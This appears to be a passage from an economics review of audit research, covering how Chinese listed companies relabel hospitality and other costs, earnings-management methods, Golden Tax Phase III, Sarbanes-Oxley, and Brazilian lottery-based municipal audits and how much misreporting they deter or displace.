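China Railway Construction, one of the country's largest builders, spent 837.5 million yuan (about $135 million) on receptions in 2012. After a public outcry, 57 people at the company were criticized, eight were punished and one faced prosecution. According to Shine's *Big state-owned firms disguise party expenses but most toe the line*, the company's next annual report had no reception line. The two other biggest spenders of 2012 also left the figure out. A stock market data service counted 64 listed companies, mostly state-owned, that had hidden it.

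Chinese internet users suspected that the reception money was now in "management fees", which had risen by almost 2.2 billion yuan. The rise is weak evidence for that, because receptions were already part of management fees in 2012 and deleting the sub-heading would not have changed the total. The rise was also more than two and a half times the old reception bill, and the company attributed it to research and salaries. Without the line, outsiders couldn't tell whether spending on receptions had gone up or down. An accountant told the newspaper that blurring the accounts in this way broke no law. It isn't misreporting either, because the company stopped publishing the figure rather than falsifying it.

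Most companies kept reporting reception expenses as a separate item. For 2013, 1,049 listed companies reported spending 6.1 billion yuan on receptions, about 2.8 billion (roughly 31 percent) less than in 2012. Some of the fall probably came from real spending cuts. But the largest spenders had dropped out of the published figures, and if the 2012 total still included China Railway Construction, its absence alone would explain 30 percent of the fall.

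### Banquets recorded as inventory

Ye and Zang (*Management World*, 2016) examined a less visible method, recording the spending as inventory. Suppose a company spends 1 million yuan on banquets and adds that amount to the cost of the goods in its warehouse. Until it sells the goods, its assets and profit are overstated by 1 million yuan and its expenses are understated by the same amount. When it sells them, the banquet spending becomes part of the cost of sales, along with steel and factory wages.

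To detect relabeling, researchers need a measure of spending that doesn't depend on the label. They can use cash payments, because a restaurant bill takes the same amount out of the bank however the company records it. If a company's cash spending on hospitality stays at 10 million yuan while the amount it records as expenses falls from 9 million to 6 million, the company must have recorded another 3 million elsewhere in its accounts.

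Li, Luo and Quan (2021), in *政府审计、公款消费与费用操纵*, used cash spending of this kind to study government audits of listed state-controlled companies, comparing changes in audited companies with changes in others. From the year of the audit onwards, audited companies recorded a smaller share of the spending as expenses, and that share fluctuated less. Relabelling could have caused the smaller share, but entries in inventory, one likely place to move the spending, fell too. Li and colleagues conclude that the audits substantially reduced consumption at public expense.

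However, Li and colleagues also raise the possibility that managers still moved some of the spending into non-operating losses, such as losses on the sale of equipment. For example, a company that loses 2 million yuan on an old machine could record a loss of 2.5 million and hide 500,000 yuan of banquet spending in it. An auditor looking for banquet spending in the inventory records has little reason to ask what the machine was worth. It is unclear how much of the improvement this would have cancelled.

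The spending also stayed "sticky" after the audits, meaning it rose more when sales grew than it fell when sales shrank by the same amount. For example, a company might spend 8 percent more on hospitality when its sales grow by 10 percent, but only 3 percent less when they shrink by 10 percent. If managers had started to treat hospitality as an ordinary business cost, it should have followed sales down more closely.

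Audits of state-owned groups have also found false accounts. Yang and Song (2019), in *国家审计与央企控股上市公司虚增收入*, note that in results published in 2017, the national auditors reported inflated revenue at almost nine in ten of the 20 central state-owned groups they had examined. Yang and Song estimate that such audits reduced inflated revenue at the groups' listed companies, both in the year of the audit and in the year the results came out. The effect was larger where the auditors had disclosed more accounting and management problems. These estimates cover only revenue, so they would not show whether companies switched from inflating revenue to understating costs.

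Companies can also respond to pressure by improving their rules on paper. In *When Does Internal Control over Financial Reporting Curb Resource Extraction?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2018) studied 8,497 annual records of Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2011. They scored each company's written controls, such as a policy on which expenses a manager may reclaim, and compared the scores with signs that insiders were taking money out, including private consumption at the company's expense. Stronger controls went with less private consumption on average, but they were significantly less effective in state-owned companies, which had been under political pressure to adopt them. State-owned companies with strong written controls were also more likely to see their chief executives promoted later, so managers could gain from adopting a rule even if nobody applied it.

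### When relabelling looks like restraint

Many studies measure executives' perks by adding up recorded expenses. When a company records the cost of a banquet as inventory instead of as a reception expense, this total falls as much as if the banquet had never taken place.

Yang Rong (2016), in *“八项规定”、高管控制权和在职消费*, studied state-owned listed companies from 2010 to 2014 and found that both total perks and the unusually high part of them fell after the frugality rules. The effect was stronger in companies under the central government and in those whose executives had less power, as one would expect if supervision restrained perks. But the companies under the closest supervision also had the most to fear from reporting large reception expenses, so they had the strongest motive to relabel them. To the extent that the perks figure came from recorded expenses, it can't distinguish real cuts from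 relabeling.

Sun (2024), *税收征管数字化抑制了企业高管在职消费吗?*, examines what happened to executive perks when China introduced a digital tax system province by province, using 32,461 annual records from 2010 to 2021. It measures perks by adding up eight recorded expenses: office costs, travel, receptions, communications, overseas training, board costs, company cars and meetings. This total would also fall if companies recorded the same spending outside these eight categories. After the system arrived, the total was about 10 percent lower, or roughly 1.4 million yuan a year for a typical company. The fall was about 14 percent in private companies, and there was no measurable change in state-owned ones.

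Sun's total still includes a banquet that a company relabels from receptions to meetings, but not one it moves to inventory, to a non-operating loss or to a vague heading such as the "Other Administrative Costs" that Ecuadorian firms favoured. Sun repeated the test with a much wider measure, all administrative expenses minus executives' pay and some write-downs. That measure also fell, which makes it less likely that companies simply moved the expenses to another administrative heading.

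But the wider measure fell by 0.7 percent of a company's assets and, judging by Sun's averages, a typical company's recorded perks were only about 0.4 percent of its assets. Much of the fall must therefore have been in something other than perks. The wider measure also excludes anything moved into inventory or non-operating losses.

Sun's comparison also fails to adjust for lasting differences between individual companies, though it does adjust for differences between industries and years. The tax system covered the whole country from late 2016, so the last five years of data include no companies outside it to compare against. The study is good evidence that recorded expenses fell, but much weaker evidence that executives actually spent less on dinners.

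### Three ways to report a higher profit

Companies also relabel costs to look more profitable. Accountants call attempts to steer the reported profit earnings management, and distinguish three kinds.

The first method uses accruals, which are income or costs that a company records at a different time from when the cash changes hands. Many depend on judgement, such as an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. A company can raise this year's profit by recording a sale early or by treating an ordinary repair as an investment, so that most of the cost falls in later years.

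A company practising real earnings management changes its operations to improve one year's figures. It might offer discounts in December to bring forward sales, produce more than it needs so that each unit seems cheaper to make, or cut research, advertising or staff training. The accounts are accurate, but these choices may harm the company's future.

In classification shifting, a company moves costs between lines of the income statement so that core profit looks higher while total profit stays the same. Core profit is what the company earns from its regular business, before one-off gains and losses. Investors pay close attention to it because it is a better guide to future profit than a one-off gain, such as one from selling land.

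The table below shows an invented company that wants to raise its core profit by 40 million yuan. In the second column, it treats 40 million of repairs as an investment (the table omits the small part of the cost that would still be charged this year). In the third, it cuts research spending, and in the last, it records 40 million of administrative costs as one-off losses.

| Millions of yuan | Before | Accruals | Real decision | Classification shift |
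|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Production costs | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Administrative costs | 200 | 160 | 200 | 160 |
| Research | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Core profit | 100 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| One-off losses | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Profit before tax | 80 | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| Tax at 25% | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

All three raise core profit by 40 percent. The first two also raise total profit and therefore the tax bill. The third, relabeling expenses, adds no tax, requires no change in the business and leaves no shortfall to make up in later years. An auditor who checks only the total will find nothing wrong.

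Moving the 40 million out of production costs also raises gross profit (revenue minus production costs) from 400 million to 440 million, while moving it out of administrative costs leaves gross profit unchanged. Fan and Liu (2017), in *Misclassifying Core Expenses as Special Items*, point out that earlier studies had not separated these two kinds of cost.

### How researchers estimate manipulation

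Researchers usually can't observe relabeling directly, so they estimate what a company's figures would normally have been and treat any gap between the estimate and the reported figures as a sign of manipulation.

To look for misreporting in accruals, researchers start with the gap between profit and cash. A company that reports a profit of 80 million yuan but takes in only 30 million in cash has accruals of 50 million. If similar companies with the same sales growth and equipment would have 35 million, the remaining 15 million is "abnormal", though it may still be honest. Newly listed companies tend to have high abnormal accruals, which many researchers had put down to misreporting. Armstrong, Foster and Taylor's *Abnormal Accruals in Newly Public Companies* (2016) found that these accruals did not appear to benefit managers, and attributed them to the companies' business activity instead.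 On this measure, a company that has just raised money and is building up inventory would look as if it were misreporting.

Estimates of real earnings management have a similar problem. Researchers compare a company's production costs, cash from sales and optional spending with what they would expect for its size and growth, so a company that drops a hopeless research project looks the same as one that drops a promising project to reach a profit target.

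To study classification shifting, most researchers build on a method that McVay published in 2006. Zhou, Song and Luo (2022) use a version of it in *原则导向会计准则与公司分类转移盈余管理*. They predict each company's core profit from the previous year's core profit, its sales relative to its assets, its accruals in both years and its sales growth, with a separate term for falling sales. They estimate the equation for each industry and year. A company's unexpected core profit is its actual core profit minus the predicted amount.

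Unusually high core profit might just mean a good year, so McVay checked whether it coincided with large one-off losses. Those losses usually come in bad years, when core profit is weak too. A company that reports unusually high core profit alongside unusually large one-off losses may have relabeled core expenses as one-off losses.

This pattern can also have an innocent explanation. A company that closes a failing factory has a one-off loss, and its core profit rises because the factory's losses no longer reduce it. The next year's results help distinguish a real closure from relabeling. In the table, the 40 million yuan of administrative costs will recur, so core profit will return to about 100 million unless the company shifts costs again. After a real closure, core profit should stay high.

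The method can also miss some of the shifting. Zhou and colleagues define core accruals as core profit minus cash from operations. When a company shifts 40 million yuan of costs, its core profit and core accruals both rise by 40 million, because its cash from operations doesn't change. Since the equation uses core accruals to predict core profit, it predicts a higher figure and treats part of the shift as normal. It also has trouble detecting a company that shifts the same amount every year, because last year's inflated profit feeds into this year's prediction.

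With these measures, researchers have found more signs of shifting where other checks are strict. *基于分类转移的盈余管理研究* (2015), a study of Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2012, reports that managers moved operating expenses into non-operating losses and non-operating income into revenue. Companies with better auditors did this more, perhaps because good auditors stop managers from manipulating accruals but are less likely to question which line a cost belongs on. But better auditors may also have different kinds of clients, so the pattern doesn't prove that they caused the shifting.

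Vague rules also seem to make relabeling easier. Zhou and colleagues scored Chinese accounting standards on how far they relied on broad principles instead of numerical limits, explicit exceptions and detailed guidance. Across 26,536 annual records from 2007 to 2020, companies whose business fell under more principle-based standards had higher unexpected core profit and lower abnormal accruals. The shifted costs appeared to come mainly from production, especially in manufacturing. The effect was small, at a few tenths of a percent of assets for a typical difference in scores between companies, and it was weaker where audit committees or large institutional investors monitored the company.

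### China's digital tax system

The best test of displacement between the three kinds comes from Golden Tax Phase III, the same digital tax system that Sun studied. It began operating in the first provinces in February 2013 and covered all of China by October 2016. It combined records from tax offices, customs, social insurance and business registers, and sent company data straight to the provincial tax authority, which left local officials less room for private deals.

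Fang and Xia (2025), in *税收征管数字化与企业盈余管理的策略性选择*, compared companies in provinces that had joined and provinces that had not. They used 7,508 annual records of listed companies from 2009 to 2016 and adjusted for lasting differences between companies.

Better tax enforcement can discourage companies from exaggerating their profit, even though tax authorities normally worry about companies that report too little. A company that inflates its profit to impress investors should pay tax on the invented part. In the table above, using accruals adds 10 million yuan to the tax bill. Better enforcement makes that tax harder to escape, so exaggerating profit becomes less attractive. The new system also made it harder to inflate revenue or profit to qualify for a tax break.

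Classification shifting avoided both problems. It doesn't change taxable profit, so the tax authority had no reason to look for it. The system used six warning indicators, such as whether a company reported the same revenue for sales tax as for income tax, and none covered how companies divided items between core and one-off.

Fang and Xia express their results as a share of the standard deviation, which measures how widely companies' estimates vary. The ranges in the table come from their margins of error.

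| Kind of earnings management | Change after the system arrived | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Accruals | −7% | −11% to −3% |
| Real decisions | −11% | −19% to −3% |
| Classification shifting | +10% | −1% to +21% |

The two falls are fairly clear. The rise in shifting is less certain, because the range just includes zero. These figures also don't give an offset rate or show how much manipulation remained, because accruals and real decisions change total profit, while shifting changes only core profit.

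The strongest support for displacement is that shifting increased most among the companies that had lost the most room to use the old methods. In the 30 percent of companies that had raised their profits most through accruals before the system arrived, shifting rose by about twice the average effect, while it did not rise measurably in the 30 percent that had done so least. Sorting companies by how much they had raised profits through real business decisions gave a similar result.

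Two other results fit less well with the idea that shifting replaced the other two methods. If it did, shifting should have risen most where the other methods fell most. In companies with few institutional investors, the other methods clearly fell, but shifting did not measurably rise. Fang and Xia take the lack of a measurable rise as evidence that the tax system had no direct effect on shifting, but it also means that nothing visibly replaced the other two methods in these companies. The group contained only 2,242 records, so a modest rise could have gone undetected.

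The timing also makes the result harder to interpret. Companies made less use of accruals and real business decisions to manipulate profits in the year the system arrived and the year after. The clear rise in expense shifting came later, when the system's effect on the other two methods had faded. Fang and Xia suggest that companies could not hold down their reported profits for long and then looked for a safer way to raise them. That is plausible, but only the first provinces to join, in 2013, had used the system for three years by 2016. Sun lists three such places, so the late rise may reflect something particular to them.

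All three changes appeared in private companies, and none was measurable in state-owned ones. This casts further doubt on Sun's result. Recorded perks also fell only in private companies after the same reform, and that is where Fang and Xia found more signs that costs were moving out of core expenses. Some of the missing perks could be among those costs, but this is a guess because neither study followed individual expenses from one line to another.

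Fang and Xia say that other studies of how the tax system affected accruals and real decisions reached widely different conclusions. There is some support from a different kind of pressure, China's anti-corruption campaign. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Lei and others, which concluded that companies relied less on accruals during the campaign and turned to real decisions and classification shifting.

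### The United States after Sarbanes-Oxley

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress tightened oversight of listed companies' accounts with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The much-cited paper *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2004; journal version 2008) found that earnings management through accruals increased steadily from 1987 until the act, then fell significantly. Real earnings management declined before the act and rose significantly after it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies switched from accrual-based to real earnings management.

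That would be a rational response, because auditors and regulators can challenge an estimate of unpaid bills but have little authority to tell a company how much to spend on advertising. The switch could still leave shareholders worse off if companies that used to exaggerate their profits on paper gave up worthwhile projects instead.

The evidence for the switch is weaker than the evidence from China. The act applied across the country, so the main comparison is between the years before and after 2002, which also differed in other ways, including the scandals themselves and the end of the stock market boom. A company that cut its advertising in 2003 may have been hiding poor results or saving money.

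By contrast, *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reports that real earnings management fell after the new regulations and stayed lower in the long run, after adjusting for other influences. Accrual-based earnings management also fell at first but later returned to its old level. On these figures, the act did not push companies towards managing earnings through real decisions in either period.

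Both studies found that accruals fell soon after the act, but they differ on whether real earnings management rose or fell, and a claim of displacement depends on a rise. In both, researchers inferred real earnings management from business decisions that looked unusual for the company, so the results depend on what they counted as usual. Showing what managers intended would take internal records, such as a memo ordering a research cut to meet a profit target.

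Chu and Chen (2021), in *审计监督、国资监管与国有企业治理*, found that Chinese state-owned companies produced more reliable accounts and did less real earnings management where government audit officials had previously worked in the supervision of state-owned assets. The improvement in the accounts was greater when the officials had more of this experience, and smaller when local political leaders interfered. An auditor who knows how a state-owned company works may be better able to recognise a research cut that makes no business sense. But the result covers only accounting quality and real decisions, so companies could still have moved costs to another line.

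## When do audits cut misreporting without moving it?

Some of the best evidence that audits can reduce misreporting outright comes from Brazil. By early 2015 the federal audit agency had audited 1,949 municipalities chosen by lottery, some of them more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) uses these repeat audits to test whether an audit changes what officials do afterwards.

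### Towns with an earlier audit

Avis and colleagues compared towns facing their first audit with towns that had been audited before, using 17 audit lotteries held between July 2006 and March 2013. Because the lotteries chose towns at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Auditors sorted the irregularities they found into mismanagement, such as storing food badly, and corruption, such as an unexplained cash withdrawal. Towns with an earlier audit had 7.9 percent fewer acts of corruption and about as much mismanagement as towns facing their first.

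The average town received 15 million reais a year from the federal government, and a sample of audit reports suggested that officials diverted 30 percent of the money. A 7.9 percent cut in that 4.5 million reais is about 355,000 reais a year. The study counted acts, not money, so this estimate assumes that the missing acts were of average size.

Avis and colleagues attribute most of the fall to fear of the law, which explains 72 percent of it in their model of how mayors behave. A past audit made a police crackdown on corruption in the town or a conviction of its mayor about 20 percent more likely. News of other towns' audits also seemed to reduce corruption. Towns with a local AM radio station had 7.5 percent fewer corrupt acts for each additional neighbour audited, while a neighbour's audit made no measurable difference in towns without local media.

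The study could have detected theft that moved between federally funded projects, because auditors inspected a random selection of them. If mayors had switched from stealing school bus money to stealing clinic money, the total would not have fallen. Avis and colleagues also tested whether mayors had learned to hide corruption better and found no support for that. But the auditors did not examine what towns bought with their own revenue, so the study would have missed any theft that moved there.

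The 7.9 percent estimate could also have missed theft that moved to another town. Lichand and Fernandes argue that vendors carry over-invoicing from audited towns to others, which would make the comparison towns look worse and the estimate too high. But if officials in the comparison towns hear about audits on the radio and steal less, the estimate is too low. The measured effect of an audit on neighbouring towns combines the two, because those towns get both the news and any vendors who move there. Theft falls in neighbouring towns with local media and barely changes in those without. That counts against large-scale displacement to neighbouring towns, although vendors may move farther away.

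### A year of higher risk

Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, worked with the same agency to test what officials do when they think an audit is likely. In May 2009, the agency randomly selected 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of these municipalities a year later. The selected municipalities therefore had a 25 percent annual risk of an audit, compared with about 5 percent elsewhere in the country.

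The higher risk applied to everything the agency inspected in those towns, but only purchasing improved.

| Irregularity | Share at normal risk | Change at higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with signs of corruption | 32% | −15 points |
| The same, where officials could limit who competed | 37% | −19 points |
| The same, where any supplier could compete | 20% | Small, possibly due to chance |
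| Households visited by a health worker less than once a month | About 50% | Almost none |
| Families receiving the wrong benefit for their income | About 14% | Almost none |

The estimate for purchases has a 95 percent range of five to 25 points. The estimate for health visits is much less precise, and the true effect could be as large as 21 points in either direction.

Zamboni and Litschig explain the pattern by whether an audit can prove wrongdoing and how severe the punishment is. Officials have to document each step of a purchase, and a false record can bring a fine or prison. A health worker can lose the job at most, and can dispute a patient's claim that the clinic was closed. The benefit programme had less fraud to begin with, probably because neighbours and local administrators can see how many children a family has and roughly what it earns. Audits add little where cheating is already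 easy to see or where auditors can't prove it.

Officials facing a likely audit might also have become better at hiding corruption. Zamboni and Litschig can't rule this out, but they found a similar fall when they counted only irregularities that are hard to hide, such as using a procedure with too little competition. The estimated fall in the money involved is less certain. The share of audited funds "involved in corruption" fell by about 10 percentage points from 18 percent, but auditors usually didn't record how much money an irregularity affected, so the researchers counted the whole sum being inspected. When they used only the amounts auditors recorded, the fall was proportionally similar but could have been due to chance.

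### Theft outside the audited third

The audits covered only certain federal transfers, which made up about a third of municipal revenue, so Zamboni and Litschig looked for indirect signs that theft had moved to other revenue. They found that towns with a higher audit risk received about as much federal money as other towns, spent about as much in total, and did not shift spending between sectors or buy different kinds of goods. Spending also stayed similar in 2011, after the higher risk had ended, so officials did not seem to be saving money to steal later.

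These checks would miss theft that shifted from one source of money to another while spending from each stayed the same. Suppose a town spends 3 million reais of audited federal money and 6 million of its own revenue, and officials steal 10 percent of each.

| Thousands of reais | Before the audit threat | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen from federal money | 300 (10%) | 150 (5%) |
| Stolen from the town's own revenue | 600 (10%) | 750 (12.5%) |
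| Total stolen | 900 | 900 |
| Total spent | 9,000 | 9,000 |

The offset rate in this invented town is 100 percent, but its spending figures don't change. Zamboni and Litschig give two reasons to expect less displacement than that. Many projects combine federal and other money, so auditors may come across a false invoice whichever fund paid it. Towns also can't save federal transfers for later years. The researchers conclude that displacement was probably incomplete, but only audits of the other funds could settle the question.

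The results also call for caution because the higher audit risk lasted only a year. In Niehaus and Sukhtankar's model, only a permanent crackdown pushes theft elsewhere, so a temporary increase in audit risk should displace the least theft. Zamboni and Litschig themselves say that only a permanent change in risk would show whether Brazil should audit more, because officials might adapt.

### Jobs at the water company

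A later study of the same programme, *Playing Whac-A-Mole in the Fight against Corruption* (Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier, 2021), did find a rise outside the audited money. It examined staffing at water companies, where mayors can often influence hiring. The 2016 data covered about 4,500 municipalities, roughly a third of which the lottery had selected at least once. Companies in the selected municipalities employed 4.5 percent more people than companies elsewhere with similar networks and numbers of customers.

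If mayors were handing out jobs instead of stealing, the increase should appear only where they had a say in hiring. It appeared in publicly run companies but not measurably in private ones. It also looked larger in companies that served a single town than in regional ones, although that difference could be due to chance. There was no sign of a gap in 2002, before the programme began. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra workers improved the service, for instance by repairing leaks faster, so some of the jobs may have been useful.

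The increase amounts to about one worker per company and costs roughly 103,000 reais a year. Lauletta and colleagues compare this cost with the 567,000 reais that Avis and colleagues estimate each town saved, including the effect on neighbours, and conclude that the extra jobs could offset almost 20 percent of the savings. The percentage is rough because it divides an estimate from one study by an estimate from another.

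The same three researchers found the opposite in town halls, where discretionary appointments fell after audits. In their study of government hiring, they estimate that total municipal employment fell by about 60 people per town, with no measurable loss in public services. The reduction persisted four to five years after the audits. By these estimates, town halls lost far more jobs than water companies gained.

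But the two results can't simply be added together, because the town hall study covers audits from the first 11 lotteries and employment from 2005 to 2008, while the water study covers all 40 lotteries and employment in 2016. Mayors may have cut back on patronage when the audits were new and later moved it somewhere safer. That would fit both results, but neither study followed the same jobs over time. Together they show that researchers can reach opposite conclusions about displacement in one programme, depending on which unaudited category they look at.

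### Danish tax returns

The Danish experiment by Kleven and co-authors (2011) also supports deterrence. It found that evasion was concentrated in self-reported income. The year after an audit, taxpayers declared more of this income, while income reported by third parties did not change.

Because both kinds of income appear on the same return, a study like this can detect movement between them. It would miss unreported income that leaves no trace for an auditor, such as cash for a weekend job. The Danish taxpayers also had fewer places to move a false claim than an Ecuadorian firm, since an employee can't invent a large category of business costs. Their response is good evidence that audits can deter people with simple finances, but weaker evidence about companies.

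### The measured cases side by side

The table lists these studies alongside the cases of displacement. "Not measurable" means the study had no common unit for the fall and the rise, or had no data on the categories where a rise might have occurred.

| Study | What the audit or check reviewed | Where misreporting or gain moved | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrillo and colleagues, revenue notices | Declared revenue | Declared costs | 96% |
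| Carrillo and colleagues, sham suppliers | False purchases | Other costs | About 27% |
| Slemrod and colleagues | Card receipts | Business expenses | Not measurable |
| Yang | Small shipments | Export processing zones | About 160%, very uncertain |
| Olken, audits | Road spending | Jobs for relatives | Not measurable |
| Olken, meeting invitations | Wages | Possibly materials | About 25%, very uncertain |
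| Afridi and Iversen | Wages | Possibly materials | Not measurable |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Nurses' attendance | Official excuses | Not measurable |
| Lichand and Fernandes | Contracts in audited towns | Vendors' contracts in other towns | Just over 100%, in contracts |
| Lauletta and colleagues, water companies | Federal money | Water company jobs | Almost 20%, rough |
| Lauletta and colleagues, town halls | Federal money | No rise found; appointments fell | Not measurable |
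| Gerardino and colleagues | Mainly auctions | Direct contracts | Not measurable |
| Shi | Short hospital admissions | Observation, often correctly | About 100%, in patients |
| Fang and Xia | Accruals and real decisions | Possibly classification shifting | Not measurable |
| Avis and colleagues | Federal money | No rise found | Not measurable |
| Zamboni and Litschig | Federal money | No rise found | Not measurable |
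| Kleven and co-authors | Personal tax returns | No rise found | Not measurable |

The seven rates range from about 20 to about 160 percent, but an average would mean little because they measure different things, and two are so uncertain that the true rate could be anywhere from zero to more than 100 percent. In addition, the hospital rate measures patients who moved from one status to another, and many of them seem to have ended up in the right one.

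The rates probably also overstate how much misreporting typically moves. A rate is easiest to calculate when both categories appear in the same records and the same unit, as revenue and costs do on a tax return, and those are also the cases where moving a false claim takes the least effort. But each rate covers only the categories that someone checked, so it may leave out some displacement.

### What separates high rates from low ones?

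Outside records seem to make a large difference to whether firms shift their misreporting. The two Ecuadorian campaigns are the best evidence because they involved the same tax and the same authority. When the authority challenged firms' revenue, they offset nearly all of the correction by claiming higher costs, because it had few records of costs. When it challenged false purchases, it could check revenue against customers' records, and firms offset only 27 percent. Fear may explain some of the difference, because the second campaign went to firms that the authority had already linked to sham suppliers.

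To cut misreporting rather than move it, outside records need to cover the line that a firm would misreport next. More records don't necessarily help if they all concern the same line. A tax authority that raises its coverage of revenue from 60 to 90 percent leaves costs as easy to inflate as before.

The second condition is whether an auditor could verify the less reviewed category. Misreporting often moved to claims that are hard to disprove months later. Nurses said they were on field duty, Chilean purchasing officers said there was an emergency, and Ecuadorian firms added administrative costs. But this condition explains where misreporting moves better than how much of it moves. A customs officer can open a crate in an export zone, and Brazil's lottery can select the town a vendor moves to for an audit, yet the estimated displacement rates in both cases were over 100 percent. Officials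 could verify the alternative in each case but were unlikely to check it soon.

A direct audit also fails when nobody can verify the category. Brazil's auditors asked about clinic opening hours, but the threat of an audit had no measurable effect. An organisation that adds such a category to its audits may pay for more checks without either deterring misreporting or moving it elsewhere.

The third condition, a fixed target, has the clearest theory but the weakest evidence. A reporter who needs a certain total should replace every false dollar that an audit removes. Ecuadorian firms behaved as if they were protecting a particular profit, and companies that promise investors a certain profit have a similar reason to shift costs. But the offset in the Philippines also appeared to exceed 100 percent, and a simpler explanation there is that the zones were cheap to use once an importer had set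 up in one. In Orissa, Niehaus and Sukhtankar looked for signs that officials wanted only a certain income and found none. None of the studies in the table measured a reporter's target directly, so they can't show whether misreporting moved because reporters had a fixed target or because the alternative was cheap.

All three conditions matter less if the person whose misreporting the audit stops doesn't control the other category. In the Brazilian experiment, purchasing officers couldn't make up for lost kickbacks by claiming family benefits or skipping home visits, so the fact that neither increased is little evidence against displacement.

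### Wide or unpredictable audits

An agency with too few staff to check everything can get some of the same effect by not revealing what it will check. In larger towns, Brazil's agency inspects only some sectors, such as social assistance or crime prevention, and chooses them by lot when it chooses the town. An official deciding where to pad an invoice can't know which sectors won't be inspected.

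In a hypothetical town with six spending categories, the audit agency can check two. An official could gain $3,000 from a false invoice in any category, but checking that category always reveals it.

| The official's average gain from a false invoice | Penalty of $10,000 | Penalty of $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency always checks the same two: in those two | −$7,000 | −$3,000 |
| Agency always checks the same two: in the other four | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |
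| Agency draws two by lot afterwards: in all six | −$333 | +$1,000 |

Choosing audits by lottery makes a false invoice unprofitable in every category at no additional cost if the larger penalty applies, but with the smaller penalty, false invoices become profitable even in the two categories that used to be clean. A lottery spreads audits evenly, so the penalty must be large enough to deter misreporting at a lower probability of being checked. Where courts are slow or penalties light, an agency may do better to check the most valuable categories every time and accept that some misreporting will move to others.

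Brazil's programme also keeps the timing uncertain. The agency held seven lotteries in 2003 and one a year from 2013 to 2015, and mayors couldn't tell in advance how many there would be. A town's chance of an audit during a mayor's term ranged from about 9 to 26 percent, depending on the state.

Puerto Rico's audits instead followed a known schedule. Zamboni and Litschig report that audits just before an election reduced corruption there by about 67 percent in the short run, compared with audits just after one. By the next round of audits, the difference had disappeared. Researchers found no sign that officials had stolen more in between to make up for it, so the audits seem to have deterred corruption temporarily rather than delayed it. Brazil's effect was much smaller but still visible when auditors returned to a town. The two countries differ in too many ways to conclude that uncertainty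 about audits made Brazil's effect last.

Gerardino and colleagues also list predictable timing as a limit of auditing, citing Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's study of fish sellers in Chile. Inspections there were less effective when they followed a predictable schedule, because sellers learned how to get around them. But if auditors never announce their visits, the person with the receipts may be away when they arrive.

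Even a letter warning of a possible audit can have a large short-term effect. *Audit threats and year-end spending by government agencies* (Engel, Jordán Colzani and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the head of Chile's national audit institution sent such letters to 100 randomly chosen agencies two weeks before the end of the financial year. Those agencies spent 33 percent less on year-end purchases than 100 others that got no letter. The reductions were largest for goods such as office supplies and paper products, which agencies may buy just to use up their budgets.

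Engel and colleagues think much of the avoided spending would have been wasteful, but this result concerns the amount spent, not false reports. An agency that put off buying paper in December might buy it in January instead. To tell a saving from a delay, a researcher would have to compare the two groups' purchases over the following months.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

A wide and unpredictable audit achieves little if the auditor has a reason to overlook problems. That risk is high when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, since an auditor who reports problems may lose the client. Gerardino and colleagues cite Duflo and co-authors (2013), who found that collusion limited the value of government-required audits carried out by private firms. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and co-authors tested a system that assigned environmental auditors to factories at random, paid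 them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

Brazil's agency has several of the same protections. The federal government pays the auditors, who get no bonus for finding irregularities. They work in teams of about 10, so a mayor would have to bribe the whole team. They normally deal with a town only once, which gives them little chance to build a corrupt relationship, and another federal body inspects their work. Zamboni and Litschig know of no reported case of collusion. These arrangements make the findings more trustworthy, but don't by themselves stop officials from moving misreporting into areas the auditors aren't allowed to examine.

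Lichand and Fernandes argue that Brazil's penalties fall mainly on officials, so a vendor can try the same arrangement in another town. They suggest punishing vendors for corrupting officials. An agency could also use a vendor's record to decide which other contracts to examine, although the vendor might then trade under a new name, as Ecuador's sham suppliers did.

### Equal scrutiny of alternative procedures

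In Chile, purchasing officers avoided auctions because auctions gave auditors more to check. Auditors found about twice as many infractions in an auction as in a direct contract. Gerardino and colleagues propose changing the audit protocols, or using different audit probabilities or penalties for auctions and direct contracts. If the comptroller examined 10 percent of auctions and 20 percent of direct contracts, an officer could expect about the same number of findings from either.

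The same number of infractions may still not mean the same risk. A missing email address in a call for bids and an invented emergency each count as one infraction, but the invented emergency does much more harm. Auditors could drop trivial checks on auctions and spend the time checking whether each emergency was real. That takes more judgement than following a checklist, so officers may find it harder to predict what an auditor will decide. They might then move purchases to products whose terms a central agency has already negotiated, which would be an improvement only if the terms are good.

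Brazil offers some indirect support for the idea. Its auditors treat both using a procedure with too little competition and splitting a purchase to avoid a competitive procedure as irregularities, and either can lead to prison. When the risk of an audit rose, towns made fewer purchases through restricted procedures, and their purchases became larger. Chilean public bodies moved in the opposite direction after an audit. The contrast fits the view that officials avoid whatever auditors examine most critically, but the two studies differ in much more than the audit protocol. A direct test would assign randomly chosen public bodies to a balanced protocol, announced in advance, and compare their purchases with those of bodies under the old protocol.

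### What broader audits cost

Zamboni and Litschig roughly estimated that the year of higher audit risk had a net benefit of $4.8 million. Funds involved in corruption fell by about $60 million across the 120 towns, and the researchers cautiously assumed that officials had actually wasted or stolen only a tenth of that, for a saving of $6 million. The 24 additional audits cost about $50,000 each, or $1.2 million in total.

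This calculation assumes no displacement, but the audits could lose most of their benefit to displacement and still pay for themselves. A fifth of the $6 million would cover their cost, so they would be worthwhile at any offset rate below 80 percent. The researchers' best estimate of the share actually wasted or stolen was 40 percent, rather than the 10 percent used here. On that figure, the audits would break even at an offset rate of 95 percent.

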